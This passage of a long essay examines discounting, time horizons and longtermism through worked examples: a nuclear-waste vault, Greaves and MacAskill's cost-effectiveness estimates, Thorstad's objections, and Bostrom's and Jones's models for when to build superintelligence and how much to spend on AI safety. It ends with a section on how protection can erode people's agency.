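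In earlier work, Chichilnisky also objected to any criterion under which what happens to sufficiently distant generations can never change a clear preference. She called this a "dictatorship of the present". Weighting by survival has the same feature, but she and her co-authors find it less troubling when the generations in question may never exist.

They also suggest that their rule may relieve the burden on people now, but it hardly does so in Arrow's example. Suppose yearly income is 100, η is 1, and each unit that people give up in the first year adds 0.01 to income in every later year. With a 0.1% extinction risk, there is a best amount to invest, but it is about 90 of the 100 units. The extinction risk removes the contradiction, but anyone who finds so large a sacrifice excessive still needs a higher η or a limit on duty.

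### Comparing running totals

In 1965 Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed another solution, the overtaking criterion, which does not depend on extinction. Under this criterion, one stream is better than another if its running total is ahead from some date onward. The future with 2 in every generation is better than the future with 1 because its total is ahead from the first generation. The criterion gives every generation full weight and does not require the total to be finite.

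This criterion gives up completeness. Let X be the stream 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and let Y be 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …

| Generations counted | Total for X | Total for Y | Lead of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The lead switches between the two streams forever, so neither overtakes the other, and the criterion does not rank them, even as equally good. In 2018 Adam Jonsson and Mark Voorneveld proposed discounting both streams and then letting the discount rate shrink toward zero. This method ranks X and Y as equal but leaves other pairs unranked. Chichilnisky and colleagues consider such gaps a serious fault, because a planner who faces a series of choices may end up with an outcome that she could not have predicted from her criterion.

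There may also be no best plan, even when overtaking can rank every available one. The mathematician David Gale described a cake that infinitely many generations have to share. If extra cake matters less to those who already have some, dividing it equally among a thousand generations is better than among a hundred, and a million is better still, but dividing it equally among all of them leaves everyone with nothing.

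### How much discounting the theorems could justify

Koopmans's conditions together imply only that δ is above zero, and Dasgupta points out that extremely low values satisfy them. A δ of 0.0001% a year, for example, gives a harm in year 40 a weight of 0.99996. Without stationarity, an evaluator could give full weight to every year for the next ten thousand years and let the weights fall only after that, and the total would still be finite. The need for a workable ranking is a reason to treat the remotest future differently at some point, or to leave some streams unranked, but it is not a reason to think a particular person's suffering matters less.

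An endless future does not make the restriction hard to judge either. If its effects stop in year 40, their running total stays at −21 after that, so the government should reject the restriction under the overtaking criterion. Today's adults could appeal to a limit on sacrifice only if losing their 10 units of protection would be ruinous for them, and even then the later harm would be just as large.

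## How far ahead moral theories look

Some decisions affect people centuries from now, and moral theories differ in how many of those effects they count. Suppose a government must store hazardous waste. A deep repository would contain it permanently. A cheap vault would leave people today 100 welfare units better off than the repository would, but after 200 years it would start to leak, causing 1 unit of harm a year for a thousand years. Each year the leak would make a few people seriously ill, though their lives would still be worth living.

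### Adding up welfare without a cut-off

Classical utilitarians set no time horizon and count every effect on anyone's welfare, whenever it occurs. They therefore compare the 100 units saved with the 1,000 units of harm and pay for the repository. They stop counting at year 1,200 only because the harm ends then.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) applies this way of counting to space settlement. If humanity settled the surrounding galaxies, with ten billion people around each of ten trillion stars, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom still concludes that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of never settling them by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

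Longtermists hold that effects on the far future are a main, or the main, consideration in what we ought to do now. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend a demanding version. In the most important decisions people face today, they argue, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and most of its benefits come after the next hundred years or so. Their argument has four main premises:

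1. The same welfare counts equally at every date.
2. The expected number of future lives is enormous.
3. People can do things now that change the chances of a good long-run future, and the change would last.
4. We should rank options by expected value, even when the chance of making a difference is tiny.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" accepts that even a modest rate of pure time preference (δ) would defeat its argument. It uses three estimates of the number of future lives. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for another million years, with ten billion lives per century. The middle estimate, 10¹⁸, and the main one, 10²⁴, allow for small chances that people settle space or that conscious digital minds exist.

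For example, they put the chance that a pandemic wipes out humanity in the next hundred years at about 1 in 22,000, and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by 1%. Each $100 then lowers the chance of extinction by about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶. Multiplying by 10²⁴ future lives gives roughly 200 million expected lives saved per $100. By comparison, $100 spent on malaria bednets saves about 0.025 lives in the near future.

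| Average lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

At the lowest estimate of humanity's future, a million years on Earth, bednets do more good than asteroid detection or pandemic preparation, and only the AI figure still supports longtermism. That figure has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, and they acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists. The asteroid figure is based on much better data, but it supports longtermism only if humanity's future is far larger than the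 lowest estimate.

Longtermists need not think about the far future in every decision. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023, later published in *Essays on Longtermism*, 2025), Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard argument for longtermism covers a few choices, mainly by philanthropists, policymakers and people choosing careers, and a few dangerous technologies. It is compatible with redirecting less than 2% of the world's output, and with the far future being irrelevant to most decisions. Toby Ord, a prominent supporter of work on extinction risk, does not accept the strong version of longtermism. In a 2024 comment under *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?*, he wrote that many more longtermists hold a weaker form.

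A longtermist would probably choose the repository over the vault, but she would first ask what else the money could do. If the government built the cheaper vault and spent the savings on preventing extinction, the vault might be better for the far future too.

### Person-affecting horizons

A person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever is decided, sets no cut-off date, as Bostrom notes. But large decisions affect who is born later (the non-identity problem), so hardly anyone in the distant future would exist under every option. In practice, the horizon is therefore near the end of the lifetimes of people alive today and those whose birth the decision does not affect. Someone with this view would choose the cheap vault, because the people who fall ill after year 200 would probably not have existed if the government had built the repository.

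This view even changes how bad extinction seems. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that extinction would cut short six billion lives by about 40 years each, a loss of 240 billion years of life. He ranks this loss alongside world poverty or disease rather than above everything else. However, if new medicine might let some people alive today live for thousands of years, the time horizon would extend that far too.

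Other person-affecting views extend further into the future. Many philosophers accept the Asymmetry, which Thomas, in *The asymmetry, uncertainty, and the long term*, describes as a duty to avoid creating bad lives without a requirement to create good ones. If the leak made some lives so painful that they were not worth living, a supporter of the Asymmetry could object to the vault however late the leak happened. "Wide" person-affecting views go further and compare the populations of two outcomes person by person, even when the individuals differ. If about the same number of people will live near the site either way, someone with a wide view would reject the vault because it leaves those people worse off than their counterparts near the repository.

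Greaves and MacAskill use a similar point to defend part of their case. Preventing extinction mostly benefits people who would otherwise never exist, and many person-affecting theorists do not count coming into existence as a benefit. But an AI takeover, or a dictator who used AI to hold power forever, might leave a huge population living under bad conditions. Preventing either outcome would improve the lives of whoever exists, even if it did not increase their number.

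### Owing each generation something definite

Some theorists ask what each generation owes to later ones instead of which course of action produces the largest sum of welfare. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing which generation they belong to. He thought they would adopt a just savings principle, which requires each generation to pass on enough capital, knowledge and working institutions for the next to establish or preserve a just society. Once just institutions are secure, a generation need not add to what it inherited, even if further saving would make its descendants much richer. Every generation owes this duty to its successors, but the duty does not grow with the number of people who might one day live.

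Rawls's principle concerns the inheritance as a whole, so it does not directly settle where to put the waste. It seems to allow the cheap vault if the government also passes on the money and knowledge to repair it. If cleaning up the leak could ruin a later society's institutions, people today would have to build the repository, no matter how much money the vault would save them.

Sufficientarians care most that everyone has enough, for instance to meet basic needs. They would ask whether the leak pushes anyone below that level. Serious illness may well do so, and then they would reject the vault unless paying for the repository pushed people below it today. They compare a person's life with a fixed threshold rather than with the life she would otherwise have had, so they can object on her behalf even if she owes her existence to the vault. They give little weight to losses above the threshold,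 which is a weakness. If medicine in year 200 could keep everyone comfortably above it, they might not object to a leak that caused 1,000 units of harm.

Rights-based theorists could object to the vault whatever its effect on total welfare. Greaves notes that a minority of writers on discounting ask whether future people have rights that nobody may violate for the sake of greater overall good. People who do not exist yet may have no rights now, but they will have rights by the time the leak reaches them. Someone who believes in a right not to be poisoned would reject the vault whether it saved 100 units or 10,000, even if it held for 2,000 years. This view needs a limit, since almost every road or factory imposes some risk on someone. Its defenders also have to explain why a person who is glad to be alive, and would not have existed without the vault, would not waive her complaint.

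Greaves and MacAskill argue that people who reject utilitarianism should still accept a form of longtermism. They think one ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal is at stake, the sacrifice is comparatively small and no serious moral constraint forbids it. They apply this principle to charitable giving and career choice. The principle would not justify the vault, because a serious constraint forbids poisoning people.

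Greaves and MacAskill also assume that tiny benefits to huge numbers of people can add up to a duty. Some philosophers deny this. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the denial would excuse a Briton who refused to fight in the Second World War because his service made almost no difference to any particular person. But nobody in their examples gives up a chance to save many identified people, and they concede that this difference may matter when money for the far future is taken from aid to people now.

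### Effects that fade or that nobody can foresee

An evaluator can give later welfare full weight and still have reasons to plan over a shorter period. If the effects of two options converge fast enough, the far future adds little to the difference between their totals. Greaves and MacAskill call this the "washing-out hypothesis". They accept it for some decisions but reject it where the world could settle into one of several lasting states. Survival and extinction are the clearest example, because humanity, once extinct, would almost certainly not evolve again.

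An unrelated event can end a difference that would otherwise last. Tarsney models this possibility in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he compares two ways of spending $1 million. Spending it on public health programmes in poor countries would produce 10,000 extra years of healthy life, while spending it on pandemic prevention research would have a small chance of averting an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of a similar size. If humanity avoids the pandemic but dies out for another reason a thousand years later, the benefit of the research ends then. If the yearly chance k of such an event is constant, the benefit lasts 1/k years on average, or 10,000 years if k is 0.01%.

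In a talk about this work, Tarsney described longtermism as "mostly robust" to the challenge, but added that much of the expected value may come from tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. A decision-maker who refuses to act on such probabilities will have a shorter horizon. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, she can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but if she takes it, the thousand will almost certainly die and no one will be saved.

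Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. It is more of a problem for individuals than for governments, since a $10,000 donation might change the risk of extinction by only one in ten billion. But ignoring small chances also causes a problem. In a long series of gambles, each could be slightly less likely to succeed than the last but have a far bigger prize. Someone who prefers the safe option at the start to the very unlikely one at the end must, if her preferences are consistent, turn down one of the steps between them. At that step, no increase in the prize would make up for a very small drop in probability.

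Cluelessness is a different problem, in which a person knows that an act will have large distant effects but not whether they will be good or bad. Even a shopping trip can change who is alive centuries later. Greaves argues that for trivial choices, a person has no reason to expect these effects to make one option better, so they cancel out in expected value. They do not cancel so easily when there are serious reasons on both sides. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have supported spreading Christianity by violence and never thought of speeding up science.

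Some philosophers respond by using a range of probabilities and calling one option better only if it comes out ahead on all of them. Longtermist options then can't be ranked above bednets if even one reasonable set of numbers favours bednets. One set that does so assumes that there will be 10¹⁴ future lives, that the risk of catastrophe is 0.001%, and that $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, in which case AI safety work would save only 0.001 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill think these numbers are unreasonable together, but admit that this is contentious. If the numbers are reasonable, the two options are unranked, which is no more a reason to favour the near term than the far future.

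These doubts matter less when the later harm is large and its cause is well understood. The vault's leak would outweigh the savings if its probability were more than one in ten. The restriction prevents 10 units of harm and could cause 31 later, so the later harm would need a probability of about one in three to outweigh the harm prevented.

### If humanity may not last

If the risk of extinction is a constant 0.1% a year, humanity's expected future is about 1,000 years. The vault's expected harm then falls from 1,000 units to about 520, and the repository is still worth building. If the risk is 1% a year, the expected future is about 100 years and the harm falls to about 14, so the cheap vault is better. The two options are equally good at a risk of about 0.4% a year.

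The same limit lowers the longtermist estimates. With ten billion lives per century, an expected future of 1,000 years contains only 10¹¹ lives. Each $100 spent on pandemics then saves about 0.00002 lives, far fewer than bednets do. The same amount spent on AI safety saves about 0.1 lives, still four times as many as bednets, but at a risk of 1% a year it would save only 0.01, fewer than bednets.

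Thorstad develops this into a general objection in *High risk, low reward*. Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the risk of extinction per century, and suppose both stay constant. Surviving the present century is then worth v/r, because it secures this century and the chance of later ones. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 0.1r, so the gain is 0.1r × v/r, or 0.1v, whatever the risk is. When the risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth raises the chance of survival by more, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel.

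Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is high. It is worth 0.5v when r is 2% but only 0.05v when r is 20%. Thorstad concludes that people who think extinction is likely cannot use that belief to show that preventing it has astronomical value, though he doesn't deny that it can be very valuable. If ten billion people live in each century, reducing the total risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, or about a billion lives, but very few projects could do that. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad identifies three errors in such calculations and argues that correcting them pushes the value of this work well below leading estimates.

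The usual reply is that humanity may face a few risky centuries and be much safer if it survives them. Thorstad calculates how much this would help, assuming a risk of 20% per century at first and 0.1% per century afterwards.

| Number of dangerous centuries | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |

The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. Leopold Aschenbrenner has used a model of economic growth to argue that risk will eventually fall, because richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that most of the danger comes from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, equipment that can push an asteroid away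 from the Earth could also push one toward it. Governments may also spend too little on safety because each would prefer that others pay.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, questions the assumption that the yearly risk is constant. At 0.1% a year, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving another 10,000 years, which seems far too pessimistic to be certain of. Some dangers, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, may threaten us once and then pass. The reply suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the yearly risk soon falls to one in a million and a 95% chance that it stays at 0.1%. Humanity's expected future is then about 51,000 years instead of 1,000, because the lowest risk dominates the average, as the lowest discount rate did in Weitzman's example.

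This is a good answer to anyone who is sure of a constant risk, but longtermists must still rely on the 5%, which the reply describes as a subjective judgement. It also does not show that work done today would raise that chance.

### When a harm cannot be undone

Most harms fade partly because people repair them, for example by rebuilding houses, repealing laws or relearning skills. People can't do this when a harm is irreversible, so an evaluator has much less to predict when judging whether it will last. Greaves and Tarsney make this point about extinction, which they treat as an exception to the general rule that the far future is difficult to influence.

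Irreversible harms matter on most of these views, even those with short horizons. A utilitarian adds up the loss for every year it lasts. Someone with a person-affecting view has to count a child's permanent injury for the rest of the child's life, perhaps eighty years. A society that permanently destroys its just institutions fails every later generation by Rawls's standard, and a permanent shortage of food or clean water would keep pushing people below a sufficiency threshold. If pollution violates people's rights and no one can remove it, the violation continues for as long as people live in the polluted area.

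Extinction is an exception because, although it is the least reversible harm, it leaves no later people who could have too little or have their rights violated. Sufficientarians and rights theorists have strong reasons to protect the people an extinction event would kill, but may have little reason to object that later lives would never begin.

Permanent losses can also be less severe than extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research group Forethought, examines the assumption that the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or extremely good, so we can improve it only by making the bad outcome less likely. If lasting outcomes in between are possible, a constitution or set of values that later people cannot change could matter for as long as one that ends in disaster, though less each year.

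Uncertainty gives another reason to avoid irreversible choices. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping an option open has a value of its own when people expect to learn more. Suppose the waste has a one-in-ten chance of being toxic enough to cause the 1,000 units of harm, and is otherwise harmless. Dumping it at sea would save 110 units compared with the repository, 10 more than the vault would. If nobody ever learns whether the waste is toxic, dumping and the vault each have an expected harm of 100 units, so dumping has an expected net benefit of 10 units and the vault has none.

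Now suppose scientists will find out within a century, and people can then move the waste out of the vault at a loss of 120 units. There is a one in ten chance that they will need to, so the expected loss is 12 and the vault is worth 88. Dumping is still worth 10, because no one can retrieve the waste from the sea. The vault keeps this advantage only if later people still have the records and the means to move the waste before it leaks.

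## A worked case: when to build superintelligence

Waiting to learn more does little harm while the waste sits safely in its vault, but it does much more if people are meanwhile dying of something the risky option might cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers such a case. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. It might cure disease and ageing if it works as intended, but it might kill everyone if it does not. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and asks when the patient should have the operation.

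He takes a person-affecting stance, which counts only the interests of people alive today. This surprised readers who knew him for "Astronomical Waste", where nearly all the value lay in future lives.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone would face the yearly death risk of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%, and could expect to live another 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as x is below 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years of life, the cut-off for x would be 33%.

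Most of those 1,400 years lie in the distant future, so the result depends heavily on the time horizon and the discount rate. Let m₀ be the yearly hazard rate without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). With pure time preference δ, a life with a constant hazard m is worth 1/(m + δ) discounted years. At 3%, the 40 years shrink to 18.2 and the 1,400 years to 32.6. Launching is better than never launching if the risk is below

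(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + δ)

The table uses this formula, which follows from Bostrom's equations. It also includes the cut-offs for evaluators who do not discount but stop counting at a fixed date.

| Years of life counted | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| All, equally | 97% |
| All, discounted at 1.5% | 61% |
| All, discounted at 3% | 44% |
| All, discounted at 5% | 32% |
| Only the next 100 years | 62% |
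| Only the next 50 years | 42% |
| Only the next 20 years | 21% |

A 3% discount rate therefore has about the same effect as a horizon of 54 years. This modest rate halves the 97% risk of death that someone would otherwise accept, which few people would guess from the 97% figure alone.

The constant hazard is convenient but unrealistic, since it implies that a child and a 90-year-old have the same chance of dying this year. If everyone instead lived exactly 40 more years, fewer of those years would fall in the distant future, and the cut-off at a 3% discount rate would be 28% rather than 44%.

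Bostrom also allows for people valuing an extra decade less when they already have centuries ahead of them. Few people would accept a coin flip that would either kill them or double their remaining years. With a utility function whose curvature he takes from health economics, the 44% falls to about 35%.

### Choosing a date

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom's timing model assumes that the risk of a launch starts at p₀ and falls by a steady fraction each year as safety research advances. While people wait, they go on dying at the old rate. If s is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the best moment to launch is when the risk has dropped to

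p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + δ + s)

If it is already lower than that, people should launch at once. The delays below, in years, come from this formula with δ = 0.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The longest delays come at intermediate rates of progress. When progress is very slow, waiting is pointless unless the risk is extreme, and when it is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary.

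The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. His constant hazard is 2.5% a year, more than three times as high. If the hazard during the wait were 0.75%, a society that starts at a 50% risk and reduces it by 10% a year should wait about 20 years, until the risk is 6%, instead of launching after 9.4 years, when it is 19%. But the people alive today would be dying at a higher rate as they aged, so the best delay is between 9.4 and 20 years.

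The best launch date also depends on how long a person expects to live. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best launch is about four months away for someone who expects to live another 10 years and nearly 13 years away for someone who expects to live another 60. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have an interest in an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay for society.

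In a more detailed version of the model, safety research speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself, and slows again as they solve the easier problems. The best plan in many of these scenarios is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He adds that the length of the pause should depend on test results, and warns that a badly run pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes.

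### How impatience changes the date

When a launch affects only how long people live, discounting always delays it. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. An evaluator with a discount rate of zero would launch at once, but one with a rate of 3% would wait 29 years. This is because the centuries a successful launch would add are mostly far off and count for little, while the years a failed launch would take away are close and keep most of their weight.

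The effect can reverse if life after a launch is also better. Waiting then postpones the better life, which an impatient person minds. The table shows the best delay in years for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Quality of life after a launch | δ = 0 | δ = 3% | δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Twice as good | 9.2 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

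If life after superintelligence is k times as good as before, Bostrom's equations imply that discounting brings the date forward whenever s(k − 1) exceeds m₀ − m₁. This requires k to be above about 1.23 if safety progress is 10% a year, and above about 3.4 if it is 1% a year.

Impatience does not make a person more willing to gamble on superintelligence when the choice is now or never, and it can make her less willing. Even if life afterwards is ten times as good, a 3% discount rate lowers the highest risk she would accept from 99.7% to 94%. If she can choose the date, however, impatience can lead her to launch sooner.

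These dates hold only if her δ is constant. Bostrom points out that hyperbolic discounters might postpone a launch indefinitely, deciding "not today" each time the date arrives. Something similar could happen even if each person's preferences are consistent over time. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each new group may have its own good reason to wait a few more decades.

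### When the gain is wealth

Superintelligence might make people richer without making them live longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) studies how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year people use it. Jones acknowledges that he made up the risk figure.

The answer depends mostly on η, the rate at which extra consumption loses value as people get richer. American policy implies that a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption. People in the model should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the 10% growth divided by the 1% risk. With η at 1 (logarithmic utility), they reach that point when they are 55 times as rich, after 40 years and a total extinction risk of 33%. With η at 2, they stop after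 four and a half years, 57% richer, with a total risk of 4%. With η at 3, the total risk is 2%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all in any of these cases.

In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the technology. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking.

| What AI brings | η ≈ 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
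| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

Even unlimited wealth justifies little risk when η is 2 or more. With η at 2, welfare per year is 7 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of today's. Welfare is therefore 6 today and can never exceed 7, and ordinary growth will bring people much of that last unit anyway. Longer life adds whole years of welfare, so its value does not diminish in this way. Halving the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, therefore raises the acceptable risk from a few per cent to more than a quarter.

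Jones then lowers the discount rate, net of population growth from births, from 1% to −0.45%. If AI brings only unlimited consumption and η is 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because a longer future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

The 91% figure depends heavily on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant, which means a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In another of his examples, a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. A utilitarian who does not discount would then accept a risk of up to 50%. That is still very high, but much of the larger figure comes from extra people rather than longer lives.

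So a longer horizon can make people either more or less cautious. It makes them more willing to gamble for extra centuries of life, as in Bostrom's model, but less willing to gamble for wealth that ordinary growth would eventually bring.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Society can also spend money on making AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to reduce the danger. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

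That would be the value of removing the whole risk, but spending may not remove much of it. In Jones's central case, the risk is 1% over the next decade, half of it is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Under those assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a risk between 0% and 2% and a wide range of values for the other terms. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65% of the simulations. Spending nothing was best in 33%, mainly those where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

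In all these results, future generations have no weight. When Jones adds concern for one future generation as large as the present one, the share of simulations that justify spending at least 1% on safety rises to 84%. So people who disagree about δ across generations can still agree to spend a good deal on safety.

It would be harder to agree on how well the spending works, because no one has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research changes the risk of extinction, and Jones chose the ranges himself. The 65% is the share of his assumptions that favour spending, which is weaker evidence than a 65% chance that spending is right.

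### If later generations count

From an impersonal point of view, which counts everyone who might ever live, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely, as "Astronomical Waste" argued. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises, the best time to launch is when further safety progress stops raising the chance of survival faster than other dangers lower it.

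Suppose again that the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. If a successful launch secures a future of the same enormous value whenever it happens, then under Binder's rule the launch comes after about 38 years, when the risk is down to 0.9%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the wait is about 170 years. On Bostrom's person-affecting assumptions without discounting, the delay was 9.4 years at the faster rate and zero at the slower one.

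A pure time preference (δ) of 3% shortens the impersonal delay from 38 years to about seven and a half, because each year of waiting reduces the discounted value of the whole future by 3%. An evaluator who counts all future people but applies this seemingly ordinary discount rate could therefore launch sooner than one who counts only the living and does not discount.

Bostrom has not published a full impersonal analysis of the launch date. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set it aside for length and may never write it.

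### Objections to the calculation

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only people alive now and, for the most part, only their wellbeing rather than what they want. Many of them care about what happens after they die. Häggström expects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life.

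Bostrom does discuss people's concern for one another. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks the two roughly cancel. This does not answer Häggström's point, because everyone in the example is already alive. If someone wants humanity to continue after her death, the people not yet born have no opposing preference to cancel hers.

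Häggström also argues that nobody may impose such a gamble without consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree, but he does not insist on unanimity, which would amount to a ban. This objection would stand even if every number in the model were right, just as a surgeon who has correctly calculated that an operation will lengthen a patient's life still has to ask the patient.

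Other readers criticised the stance itself, and some compared it to being willing to kill anyone to live longer. Bostrom replied that he would not call the person-affecting view correct, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and so is worth working out separately. He added that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care little about foreigners. His reply is a fair defence of the exercise, but it is less help to a reader who sees the surgery comparison on its own, because the comparison leaves out everyone not yet born.

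Bostrom says in a footnote to the paper that the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch kills, which led to a sharper criticism. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 96% of people and give the other 4% another 1,400 years each. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 56, so the go/no-go rule would favor launching. Almost everyone would reject that conclusion because they object to killing most people for the benefit of the rest, not because they discount the 1,400 years. A total of life-years doesn't reflect that objection.

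The model also treats death as the worst outcome. Some readers fear that superintelligence could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. If such a life were as bad as life after success would be good, and lasted as long, a 10% chance of it would cancel a 10% chance of success.

Several critics argued that the alternative to superintelligence need not be death at the usual age, because medicine might lengthen lives without it. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait, though he expects new treatments to take time to pass through trials and reach most people. The wait could be much longer. If ordinary medicine cut the mortality rate by 90%, a society that starts at a 50% risk from superintelligence and reduces it by 10% a year should wait about 32 years, even if it counts only people alive today and does not discount. That is close to the 38 years on the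 impersonal view.

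## How protecting people now can cost them agency later

Calculations like Bostrom's measure how long and how well people live, on the assumption that the people themselves stay much the same. But protection can change people's agency, meaning their ability to form their own aims and act on them effectively, including the skills and options this takes. Someone whom others keep safe for years may end up with less agency than she began with. This is one way a restriction could help in year 1 and do harm from year 10.

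### How protection reduces agency

The simplest mechanism is lack of practice. A driver who gives up driving for five years gets worse at it, and a child whose parents never let her cook does not learn how. The loss is gradual and usually reversible, but relearning a skill exposes people to its dangers when they are least able to handle them.

Protection also tends to remove small dangers and leave large ones, because small ones are easier to stop. A person may then face a major crisis without ever having handled a minor one. Forest fires offer an analogy. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) simulated fires under several firefighting policies. When crews fought every fire as hard as they could, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% when nobody fought fires.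 As the simulated climate grew drier, the area burned each year doubled every 14 years under the toughest policy and every 39 years with no firefighting, though it started much smaller under the toughest policy. These results are simulated, and a forest has no agency, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence about people.

Protected people can also lose options, often permanently. Many opportunities, such as an apprenticeship or a childhood friendship, are available only at certain ages or while certain people are around. A woman who leaves a protective home at thirty can still learn to manage money, but she can't go back and make friends at school.

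People also come to rely on their protector, so they sell their car, stop saving or move away from relatives who might have helped. These choices are sensible if the protection will last. They do little harm until the protection fails or the protector starts making demands, so figures collected before then will not include the later harm.

People's aims can adapt to what they are allowed to do. Someone who cannot travel, for example, may stop wanting to. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Such preferences make the loss of agency hard to detect, because a person who no longer wants what she has lost may truthfully report that she is content.

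Protective powers often outlast the danger that justified them. Officials have a reason to keep a rule, because they will be blamed for the next accident if they lift it, while nobody will blame them for the skills people never acquire under it. Kreider and colleagues report that many land agencies have cultures and policies that reward putting out even mild fires, and that the public expects this. Such a policy can also build its own support, since people who encounter only extreme fires are, they suggest, less likely to see any value in mild ones.

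### Agency as a stock

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a steady benefit can hide a gradual loss. Suppose a policy prevents 5 welfare units of harm a year. The protected person starts with a stock of 100 points of agency. The stock stays level while she practises but shrinks by 5% a year when the policy stops her from practising. Each lost point makes her life 0.2 units worse every year, because she manages other things less well. The balance in year t is therefore

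5 − 0.2 × (100 − 100 × 0.95^t)

| Year | Agency left | Cost of lost agency that year | Balance that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | 1.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 2.9 | +2.1 | +9.2 |
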